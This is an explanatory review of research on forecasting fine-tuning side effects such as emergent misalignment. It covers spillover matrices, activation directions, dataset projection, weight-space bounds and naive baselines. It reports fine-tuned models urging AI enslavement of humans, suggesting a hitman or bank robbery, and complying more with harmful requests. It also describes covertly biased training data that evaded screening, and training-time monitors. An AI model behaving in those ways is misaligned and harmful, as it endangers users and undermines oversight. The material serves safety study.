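# Should predictions of training side effects from a model's internals have to beat naive baselines?

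## Predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already produce fluent text. Developers use it to give a model a skill, tone or character trait, but it usually changes other things too. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving violent advice, and one fine-tuned to cooperate may refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers now try to predict these side effects before training, often from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The apparent quality of these predictions depends a good deal on what they are compared with.

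A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training sets the weights using an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them using far less data and computation. Türkoğlu reports in *Large Language Models* (2026) that pre-training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while a round of fine-tuning on example answers took 4.9.

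Supervised fine-tuning pairs prompts with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. Preference-based fine-tuning uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict people's rankings, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning in the narrower sense has the model write its own answers and rewards those that pass a check, such as a correct result in mathematics. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as mostly about format and instruction-following, and preference training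 as mostly about style.

All of a model's behaviours share the same weights, so training for one can disturb others. Türkoğlu recounts an early instance in which preference training lowered the scores of InstructGPT, a descendant of GPT-3, on some public language tests, and mixing pre-training text back in recovered only part of the loss. The side effects that have since drawn the most attention are changes in a model's character rather than losses of skill.

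### Two side effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security hole that the answer didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding problems. It also changed in ways unrelated to code, asserting that AI should enslave humans and suggesting a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley, Warncke and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

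In control experiments, models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not show this behavior. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching purposes. The authors hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

The effect also occurs outside code and supervised training. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance proposed robbing a bank to a user who needed money, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced misalignment. The size of the effect varies widely by model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets of this sort. Ministral-3-14B changed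 drastically, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

Training data can have harmful side effects even when, unlike insecure code, it looks harmless. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of cooperative behaviour, and compliance with harmful requests rose in all three, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Punitiveness rose by 0.62, while agreeableness and care for the user each fell by 0.52. A prediction based on the traits that accompany cooperation in people would have got the direction of all four changes wrong. The fall in agreeableness also fits poorly with the after-the-fact explanation that a cooperative model goes along with whatever anybody asks. Arora, Schluter and colleagues, in *How Value Induction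 Reshapes LLM Behavior*, similarly warn that some values developers instil on purpose can make a model more sycophantic or more addictive.

### The spillover matrix

To study such effects in bulk, one needs a vocabulary. Call the trait or dataset that a training run targets the donor. A recipient is any other trait whose change somebody then measures, and the change itself is the spillover. With many donors and many recipients the results fill a table, the spillover matrix, which has a row for each donor and a column for each recipient. Here is a corner of the one that Hunter and colleagues built:

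| Donor | Compliance with harmful requests | Punitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Spitefulness | +1.2 | +0.65 |

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same layout for steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. The rows are the steered behaviours, and the columns are 67 behaviours that steering might disturb.

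Filling a cell takes two rounds of testing. Researchers put the same questions to the model before and after training, and a second language model, the judge, grades every answer for the recipient trait, typically from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The cell is the difference between the two sets of grades after some rescaling. Hunter and colleagues first stretch the grades near 0 and 100, where there is little room left to move, and then divide by the spread of scores across prompts, so that +1 means a rise of one standard deviation. Domingues and colleagues instead count how often a behaviour occurs and express the rise as a share of the room that was left:

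Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of test cases before training and 80% after, the raw change is 20 points but Δ is 0.5. On this scale, a trait that was already common can look very easy to change. Deception is one such trait, with starting rates between 46% and 70% in the paper's models.

When Hunter and colleagues had a second model re-grade 1,200 answers, its grades agreed closely with the judge's, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A bigger worry than the judge's reliability may be that both studies trained each combination of model and donor only once, so part of each cell's result could be due to chance.

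### Activations and directions

As it processes text, a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In a model of moderate size, each list holds several thousand numbers and can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) states it, is that many concepts people recognise, such as sentiment or harmfulness, correspond approximately to directions in this space.

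A common way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write matched pairs of stories, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and ran them through the model under study. The direction is

v = μ(concept) − μ(opposite)

where each μ is the average activation over the stories on one side. Researchers can then measure how far a new activation lies along v, which serves as a reading of how strongly the concept is present. They can also add v to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering. When a user asked Qwen3-8B to argue for itself against similar systems, steering towards overclaiming produced "My vast knowledge and exceptional intellect are second to none".

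Estimates of a direction vary widely when they are based on too little text. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. With eight stories per side, two independent estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, while estimates from 500 stories per side were nearly identical. Anyone who predicts side effects from the angles between trait directions should therefore know how stable the estimates of those directions are.

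There is some reason to hope that directions are relevant to side effects. In GPT-4o, OpenAI found a direction that became more active after training on incorrect answers and was otherwise most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and steering the other way reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models, which is good evidence that it plays a causal role. But the researchers identified this direction by examining models that were already misaligned, and a forecast has to work without access to such models.

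### Scoring a forecast

Four scores recur in this field. Spearman correlation ranks the cells of the matrix by predicted spillover and again by measured spillover, and reports how well the two orders agree, from −1 to 1. It ignores size, so a forecast that is twice too large everywhere still gets full marks. Held-out R² does take size into account. It is the share of the variation among cells that the forecast explains, computed on cells that played no part in fitting it:

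R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect forecast gets 1, predicting the overall average for every cell gets 0, and a worse forecast than that gets a negative number.

The other two scores, AUROC and the Brier score, suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a given failure appears after training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared received a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC can also measure how well a direction detects a concept. The eight-story directions of Scherbakov and colleagues were unsteady, but they still had a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 at telling new stories apart, which shows that a direction can sort texts well even when it is only roughly right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where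 the outcome is counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

### Why predict before training?

A forecast of side effects would be most useful for large models, where it could rule out some of the experiments needed to develop a training recipe. For a small model, developers can train it and look at the result. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B took 28 to 42 minutes on one graphics processor, while the forecast took less than eight. Saving half an hour would not justify developing a forecasting method. Lambert quotes the report on a larger model, Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters in its larger version. Its developers tried four settings for the supervised stage alone, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, or almost 37,000 processor-hours in total. Lambert estimates that working out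 the recipe beforehand can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs.

Forecasts could also help people choose training data when reading it isn't enough. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on examples that people and language models had screened for any connection with Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as a favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o both failed to flag the dataset. *Where do LLM values come from* gives a less practical reason for forecasting, which is that predicting a behaviour would be better evidence of understanding it than tracing it back to training examples. Existing methods can find the examples that most influenced a bad behaviour, but every behaviour has a most influential example, and finding it doesn't explain why examples with the opposite influence didn't prevail.

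Forecasts could also help auditors decide what to check first. Hunter and colleagues conclude that developers should repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, benign or otherwise. This is sound advice, but following it takes a lot of work. The benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, for example, has 3,202 test items for just eight behaviours and requires ten answers to each open-ended prompt. Betley and colleagues, whose own result surprised researchers in the field, want frameworks that help anticipate problems caused by fine-tuning.

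These uses require different comparisons. Someone choosing between datasets with one danger in mind compares donors within a column of the matrix, while someone deciding what to audit after a training run compares recipients within a row. A forecast might be good for one comparison and useless for the other, and we couldn't tell from a single score over the whole matrix.

This could happen because some traits seem to shift under almost any training. Cooperation and spitefulness are close to opposites, yet in the corner of the matrix shown earlier, training for either one raised both compliance with harmful requests and punitiveness. In Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models that Hunter and colleagues tested, compliance rose by 0.56 on average across training runs aimed at other traits. Domingues and colleagues found that deception shifted the most in nine of thirteen datasets.

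Suppose a predictor built from activations correlates well with the measured spillover. The correlation may reflect something specific to cooperation that bears on compliance, or only that compliance rises easily. The second could happen if a trait's direction has a large generic component that many datasets align with, a possibility that *Where do LLM values come from* raises about its own method. The correlation could be equally high in either case. A baseline that ignores the activations and predicts each trait's usual change might do just as well. Should a prediction from a model's internals have to beat that baseline before we count it as a success?

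## How predictions are made from activations and their geometry

Any forecast of a spillover is a number calculated from some representation of the recipient and usually of the donor too. The baseline that predicts each trait's usual change leaves out the donor. Activation-based methods represent the donor as a direction, a set of training examples or a gradient, and each choice rests on different assumptions about what training does to a model. Some well-known "predictions", however, come from models that have already gone through the training in question.

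### Comparing trait directions

The simplest method builds a direction for every trait and predicts a large spillover from trait A to trait B when their directions are close. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) build these directions in a typical way in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each trait, they write five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that embody it and five that contradict it. They pair each prompt with 30 user questions and record the activation at the last token before the model answers. They then compute the usual difference of averages between the two sets of 150 activations and scale it to length one. They choose a layer where adding the directions changes the model's writing strongly without making it incoherent.

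*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a stricter contrast. The model reads the same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical token for token, any difference in the activations must come from how the prompt describes the speaker.

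Given directions for A and B, the forecast is their cosine:

cos(v_A, v_B) = (v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

The cosine is enough to rank pairs of traits, but it doesn't give the size of the side effect. To forecast sizes, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* fits a straight line from cosine to side effect on pairs that the researchers have already measured. So even this very simple method requires measuring some side effects before it can predict the rest.

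A more awkward problem is that trait directions are related to one another. In every model that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the directions for desirable traits had positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the directions for undesirable traits. A high cosine between two traits may therefore reflect a general contrast between good and bad behaviour, and little that is specific to those traits.

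There are two standard corrections. Whitening rescales the space so that activations on ordinary text vary equally in all directions. It replaces v with Σ^(−1/2)v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations. Since a limited sample of text gives a poor estimate of Σ, the steering study blends it with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / d)I

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr Σ is the sum of the variances, and λ sets the strength of the blend. The other correction finds the direction u that the trait directions share most strongly and removes it from each trait direction v, leaving v − (v · u)u.

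These corrections can matter a great deal. Take v_A = (3, 1) and v_B = (3, −1), and suppose that activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. With no blending, the results are:

| Treatment | A | B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Whitening | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Shared component removed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The same pair of traits can look similar, unrelated or opposed depending on how the activations are treated, and the geometry alone doesn't show which is right. In the steering study, the best treatment differed from model to model, and the only way to find it was to check against measured side effects.

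The method also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning while the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Directions taken from early checkpoints of Olmo 3's pre-training still steered the finished assistant. This shows that pushing activations along the direction still changes the trait, but not whether a given round of fine-tuning will push them that way.

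### The symmetry problem

Cosine has a further defect, which no correction of this kind can repair. Let f be any symmetric measure of similarity, so that f(u, w) = f(w, u). Let T be any treatment that applies to all directions alike, such as whitening, and let g be any rule that converts similarity into predicted spillover. Then

prediction(A→B) = g(f(Tv_A, Tv_B))

= g(f(Tv_B, Tv_A)) = prediction(B→A)

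Real side effects often lack this symmetry. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Hunter and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in fine-tuning, where eliciting spitefulness shifts a model's reasoning style far more than the reverse.

If the two measured spillovers are a and b, the best symmetric forecast is their average for both, which leaves a total squared error of (a − b)²/2. With spillovers of +0.5 and −0.3, that forecast is +0.1 for both, which has the wrong sign for the second.

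Multiplying each cosine by the amount the recipient usually changes would make the forecasts for A→B and B→A differ, but the difference would come entirely from the recipients' averages. Crediting the geometry for the combined forecast's score would therefore be a mistake.

### Projecting the training data

A trait direction also represents a training run only crudely. Two datasets aimed at the same trait get the same forecast, even though small differences in the data can matter a lot. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the same code didn't when the user in the examples had asked for it. Dataset projection instead uses the training examples themselves. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) credit the method to Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors, which is another name for trait directions, and restate it as follows.

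Take a training example with prompt x and response y. Let the untrained model write its own response y′ to the same prompt, record the activations for both, and project the difference on the direction of the recipient trait:

s(x, y) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The forecast for the trait is the average of s over the dataset. Suppose a training answer lies at 5 along a direction for recklessness and the model's own answer lies at 2. Then s is 3, and the example pulls the model 3 units towards recklessness. If the model's own answer also lay at 5, the pull would be zero, however reckless the text, because the model would have nothing to learn.

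Generating the model's own responses takes much of the time. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds for the full method and 57 seconds for a version that drops y′ and uses v · a(x, y) alone. The faster version gives high scores to text the model would have written anyway. Otherwise, the method needs only access to the activations, the dataset, and a direction for each recipient. *Where do LLM values come from* builds directions for 265 values from example responses that favour each value, and got similar forecasts from just 1% of a dataset.

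Why should an activation difference predict what training does? Kowal and colleagues derive it from influence functions, which estimate how a measured behaviour φ would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

L is the loss on the example (how badly the model predicts it), ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Let φ be the activation along v on some test prompt. Replace H with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring how the loss curves. The formula still contains a matrix that describes how a weight change prompted by the training text carries over to activations on the test prompt. Replace that with the identity as well, and what remains is the gradient variant of dataset projection:

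s = −v · ∇ₐL

where ∇ₐL is the gradient with respect to the activations. The negative gradient is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more likely. Substituting the difference between the training response and the model's own response for that gradient gives the projection formula.

These are large simplifications. Without the carry-over matrix, the formula no longer includes the test prompt, so the forecast is the same whatever prompt the model is tested on. But emergent misalignment is surprising because the test prompts are so different from the training prompts.

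For preference data, *Where do LLM values come from* replaces the model's own response with the rejected one:

s = v · [a(x, chosen) − a(x, rejected)]

This formula fits what DPO rewards, but it ignores how the model behaved before training. In one harmlessness dataset, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the formula predicted a safer model. Training made the model less safe, probably because even the chosen responses were much less safe than those it would have written itself. The formula also implies that swapping the chosen and rejected responses would exactly reverse the effect. When the researchers swapped them in part of Olmo 3's preference data, the changes were larger and tracked safety more closely than with the original data. The model was apparently easier to push towards refusing than away from it.

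Averaging also assumes that examples pulling in opposite directions cancel out. Because a value's direction may be partly generic, *Where do LLM values come from* uses projections only to rank values against one another for a given dataset, within a row of the spillover matrix. It doesn't treat a positive projection as a sign that the value will rise. The alternative is to compare datasets along one direction, within a column. This avoids comparing the directions of different traits, but forecasting from it requires earlier training runs with known results.

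### Carrying a direction through the layers

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* deals with the symmetry problem by representing donor and recipient differently. The donor is still a steering direction v, which the researchers add at one layer. The recipient is a probe r, a linear model that uses activations from a few layers later to estimate how strongly a response shows the behaviour. A matrix W connects the two layers.

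To build the forecaster, the researchers first collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered responses, depending on the model. They save the activations at both layers and have a judge grade every response for all 67 behaviours. The grades serve to train one probe per behaviour. The activations serve to fit W by ridge regression, which looks for the matrix that best turns earlier activations into later ones while keeping its entries small:

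minimise Σ ‖h(later) − W h(earlier)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The predicted effect of steering A on behaviour B is then

⟨Wv_A, r_B⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up. In words: push along A, see where the push ends up a few layers on, and check how far that lies along the probe for B.

A two-dimensional example shows how the two forecasts for a pair can have opposite signs. Let A be thoroughness and B the disclosure of uncertainty, with v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). Let the probes be r_A = (1, 0) and r_B = (0, 1), and let W have the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then

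Wv_A = (1, 0.5), so A→B = 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = +0.5

Wv_B = (−0.5, 1), so B→A = −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5

Each behaviour also raises itself by 1, as it should. The cosine between v_A and v_B is zero, so the older method would have predicted no side effect of A on B or of B on A. Applying W to both v_A and v_B and taking the cosine of the results wouldn't help, because that measure is also symmetric.

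The number of ordinary responses is a small fraction of the roughly 128,000 steered responses that the researchers needed to measure the matrix. A recipient needs only a probe, so the method covers behaviours that steering fails to produce. But some behaviours are hard to recognise from activations. Only 42, 37 and 46 of the 67 behaviours had probes that met the researchers' standard in the three models.

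The main assumption is that patterns in ordinary text still hold when someone intervenes on the model. The fitted matrix W captures how activations at two layers vary together without steering. If thorough responses also tend to be polite, W and the probes may link thoroughness to politeness even where changing one doesn't affect the other.

Extending the method to fine-tuning would be harder because fine-tuning, unlike steering, may change the layers that W describes. The extension would also need a substitute for v. The average activation difference from dataset projection is an obvious candidate, but using it would mean accepting the assumptions of both methods.

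### Injecting the dataset into the untrained model

All the methods so far require somebody to build a direction or a probe for the recipient. *From Data to Behavior*, by Wang and colleagues, dispenses with this and watches what the model does. Its method, Manipulating Data Features, starts by running the untrained model over the training examples. At each layer it averages the activations at the last token of each example:

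h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

The researchers then put test questions to the untrained model and, while it answers, replace the activation a at every layer with

a + αh

where α sets the strength. The forecast is the average score of the resulting answers, for instance the share that name Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader. The model writes ten answers to each question, and its weights never change.

This resembles steering, except that the method doesn't subtract an opposite average. The average h contains whatever training on the dataset would subtly instil, along with everything else the examples share, such as their language, their format and the fact that the text is about to end. Wang and colleagues have evidence that the average contains the relevant signal. They decoded activations from normal data and from a dataset that covertly favoured New York City. The city's name had about the same probability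 in both early in the examples, but a higher probability in the biased data towards the end.

The choice of α is a weak point. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and took the best result as the prediction. With 32 examples from the Reagan dataset, the prediction was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, by which point the model tends to produce repetitive nonsense. If "best" means closest to what training actually did, the procedure uses the result it is supposed to predict. To avoid this, α would have to be fixed beforehand, perhaps by tuning it on other datasets.

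The method also finds only the side effects that the test questions can bring out. For example, it would miss the one involving Reagan if no question asked about favourite leaders.

### Geometry in the space of weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which in turn changes its activations. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, therefore look for the source of side effects in the geometry of the weights. They build their analysis on the Jacobian J_x, a table of how much a small change in each weight would change each of the model's outputs on input x.

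The rows of the Jacobians at the training examples span a set of possible weight changes, the fine-tuning tangent space. When there are few examples and the weights move little, gradient descent stays close to this space. For inputs outside the training set, define

K = average of J_xᵀJ_x

To a first approximation, a weight change Δ alters the outputs on those inputs by an average squared amount of ΔᵀKΔ. The tangent-space overlap γ is the smallest effect that any change within the tangent space can have, relative to its length:

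γ² = min ΔᵀKΔ / ‖Δ‖²

Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

spillover ≥ c(γ‖r‖ / σ)²

Spillover here means half the average squared change in output on the other inputs. The vector r is the gap between the model's original outputs and the training targets, σ is the most that the training Jacobian can stretch a weight change, and c is a constant. The idea behind the proof is that closing the gap requires a weight change of length at least about ‖r‖/σ, and any such change within the tangent space moves the other outputs by at least γ times its length.

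Suppose a model has two weights, w, and its output is w · x. Training it to raise its output by 1 on the input (1, 0) moves the weights by (1, 0). The output on (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, and γ for that input is 0.6. On the input (0, 1), γ is zero and the output stays the same. Training in smaller steps wouldn't reduce this spillover, since the weights would still have to move the same distance in the same direction. In the paper's experiments, penalising movement of the weights reduced that movement, but substantial spillover remained where the overlap was large.

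The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions, though. It assumes a squared-error loss, whereas language models normally train on the log probability of the next token. It also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. Because γ is a minimum over the whole tangent space, the bound tends to weaken as the dataset grows. The experiments used only linear regression and small networks with 80-dimensional inputs. Since the result concerns squared changes in output, it doesn't show whether a trait will rise or fall. The theorem helps explain why side effects are hard to avoid, but researchers can't yet use it to fill in a spillover matrix.

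Nadaf's work includes a calculation in weight space that does give a sign, and it runs on a real language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For prompts unrelated to the training data, Nadaf defines a margin M, the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The forecast is

R = ⟨∇M, u⟩, with u = −sign(∇L)

where u is the direction of the first step that a common optimizer, Adam, would take on the dataset. If R is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. The data requirements are the training set and a collection of paired answers.

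R is hard to interpret by itself. When rescaled to a cosine, it was 0.0192 for insecure code and higher, 0.0233, for ordinary benign chat. R gave the expected result only in a closely matched comparison, where insecure code had a higher R than the same code in an educational setting for 69% of 75 groups of prompts. R also correlated with how far the margins later moved, but Nadaf attributes most of this correlation to some prompts having margins that move easily whatever the training data. The usual-change baseline exposes the same problem in a spillover matrix, where some traits move easily whatever the training data.

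### Detecting a change and predicting one

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the direction OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o. According to the abstract, a "toxic persona" feature can be used to predict whether a model will show emergent misalignment. Their work is quite different from the forecasts above.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text and got 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. Next they steered the model with each of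 the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, including the toxic persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models with a better control. They compare the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field:

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(misaligned) − Zᵢ(aligned)

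where Zᵢ is the average activation of feature i over all tokens and prompts. A feature that rises merely because both datasets are about medicine cancels out. Even so, the size of the rise didn't correlate with how well a feature worked for steering, so a large Δᵢ is only a reason to investigate further.

All of this requires a fine-tuned model, so it detects side effects rather than predicting them before training. Detection can still be very useful. The toxic persona feature's activation sometimes rose before OpenAI's tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment, so the researchers propose using such features as an early warning.

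Nghiem and colleagues apply the same idea during training. Every ten steps they run 115 neutral prompts through the current model and measure how far its average activation h(k) at step k has drifted along each of seven trait directions d:

drift = [h(k) − h(0)] · d

A regression fitted on earlier training runs turns the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised the alarm by the time measured misalignment passed the danger threshold. That could let a developer stop the run early and skip a good deal of testing, but the monitor can't help a developer choose between datasets before training starts.

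A prediction needs only the original model, the planned training data and perhaps results from other runs. If a method also needs activations from the model after some of the planned training, it is a detection. The two shouldn't be ranked together, because a detector has access to part of the effect that a predictor has to guess. The natural comparison for a detector is a direct test of the model's behaviour, and for a predictor it is a guess made without looking inside the model.

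Once researchers have found a feature by comparing models, they can also use its direction as v in a dataset projection to score the next dataset before training on it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start with the data instead. They compute features for the chosen and rejected responses in a preference dataset and test which ones differ significantly between the two. Each feature that differs is a hypothesis about what the model will learn.

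Their justification starts from a standard result about preference training. If π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, the ideal trained model π satisfies

log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here cᵢ scores how strongly response y shows concept i, and β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. Any concept that correlates with the preferred answers adds its own term, whether or not the developers meant to reward it. Splitting the reward this way assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful for character traits. In *Where do LLM values come from*, many values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse. A feature that separates chosen from rejected responses may therefore only correlate with the feature that training will strengthen.

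## Naive baselines and the information each one uses

Naive baselines make predictions without looking inside the model, but they differ in how much data they need. Some need none, while others need two dozen finished training runs or someone else's results on the same dataset. These requirements determine when a forecaster could use each baseline and what information a more elaborate method needs to beat it.

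### Baselines that ignore the donor

The simplest baseline predicts no change in any cell. It needs no measurements, and it is often right. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would raise a given failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. (They are not the Chen and colleagues of the persona-vector work.) The answer was yes in 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who always says no is right 78% of the time and gets a Brier score of 0.22.

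The overall base rate is the share of yes answers in earlier runs, across all types of failure. In this benchmark it was 25%, and a forecaster who gave every test case a 25% chance would get a Brier score of 0.17. For a matrix of sizes, the equivalent baseline is to predict the overall mean in every cell. Neither baseline can rank cells, because each gives every cell the same forecast.

The recipient mean uses one more piece of information, namely which trait the forecast is about. For the effect of donor A on recipient B, the forecast is

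Ŝ(A→B) = average of S(A′→B) over all measured donors A′ except A and B

To forecast how training on trait A changes trait B, this baseline averages the change in B across training runs. It excludes the run that targeted A because that run contains the answer, and the run that targeted B because the change there isn't a side effect. In a matrix of 24 traits, that leaves at most 22 cells to average.

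Several recent papers use this baseline under different names. Hunter and colleagues call it drift, and average over runs that used the same model and training method. The per-target mean in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* is the same average with steered behaviours as the donors. Chen and colleagues' failure-mode base rate averages how often a failure such as deception appeared in earlier runs, rather than how large the effect was. Their failure-mode majority vote rounds that share to a yes or a no. All these forecasts depend on the recipient and ignore the donor. Drift covers only one model, while the failure-mode base rate pools runs from 12 models and 20 datasets, so a forecaster can apply it to a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

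Another baseline uses the shift after training on neutral data. Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on datasets built like the others but not aimed at any trait. The baseline predicts that recipient B will shift under every donor as it did in those runs. This takes three training runs instead of two dozen.

The recipient mean can differ a lot from the neutral shift, though, because it also contains whatever the donors have in common. Domingues and colleagues matched twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with controls that had the same prompts but good answers. Training on the controls left the measured behaviours almost unchanged, while training on the harmful datasets raised deception considerably in seven of eight models. A recipient mean computed from those harmful datasets would measure how easily bad data produces deception, not how easily training in general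 does.

Chen and colleagues build the neutral shift into the outcome itself. They count a failure as having appeared only if its rise is statistically significant and also exceeds a threshold, which they set for each model and failure mode from six runs on benign question-and-answer data:

threshold = average benign shift + K × spread of the benign shifts

Chen and colleagues choose K separately for each model so that at most 5% of held-out benign runs count as failures. A baseline that predicts the neutral shift is of little use here, because the definition of failure already removes that shift. Setting the threshold also takes six training runs on the target model. Chen and colleagues don't give the threshold to the language models they ask for forecasts, because someone forecasting before training wouldn't have it either.

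### Baselines that borrow from similar cases

Other baselines do use the donor. If other models have already been trained on the same data, a forecaster can copy what happened to them. Hunter and colleagues predict each model's spillovers from those of the other two models they trained. Chen and colleagues take a majority vote among up to 12 other models trained on the same dataset, and fall back on the base rate when there are none. Copying can pick up effects peculiar to a pair of traits. For example, if cooperation data made other models punitive, the forecaster predicts that it will make this one punitive too. Copying depends on those earlier training runs, but a related baseline requires no training. The forecaster tells the model in a system prompt to show trait A and then measures trait B.

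Another baseline copies the results of the most similar donor already measured on the same model. It requires that donor's whole row of the matrix and a way to judge similarity. The steering study uses the cosine between steering directions, which come from the model's internals, so its nearest-neighbour baseline is only partly naive. A forecaster could instead choose the neighbour from written descriptions.

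Text similarity needs no measurements. It compares the descriptions of A and B, such as the judge's grading rubrics, and predicts larger side effects when the wording is more alike. Like the cosine between directions, it is symmetric and doesn't by itself give the sizes of the effects.

### The parts of a cell

What each baseline can know becomes clearer if we split a cell into four parts:

S(A→B) = m + d_A + r_B + p_AB

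Here m is the overall mean. The donor effect d_A is A's row average minus m, and the recipient effect r_B is B's column average minus m. The pair-specific effect p_AB is the remainder. The overall-mean baseline gives only m, and the recipient-mean baseline estimates m + r_B. Copying from other models, copying a similar donor and comparing descriptions are meant to also estimate p_AB.

Take an invented matrix with four donors and three recipients:

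| Donor | Sycophancy | Power-seeking | Refusal | Donor average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Brevity | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Humour | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Caution | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Recipient average | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The overall mean is 0.2. Every donor also averages 0.2, so the donor effects are all zero. The recipient effects are +0.7, +0.1 and −0.8. Subtracting these from the cells leaves the pair-specific effects:

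| Donor | Sycophancy | Power-seeking | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Brevity | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Humour | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Caution | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The effect of humour on refusal, for example, is 0.2 + 0 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.8.

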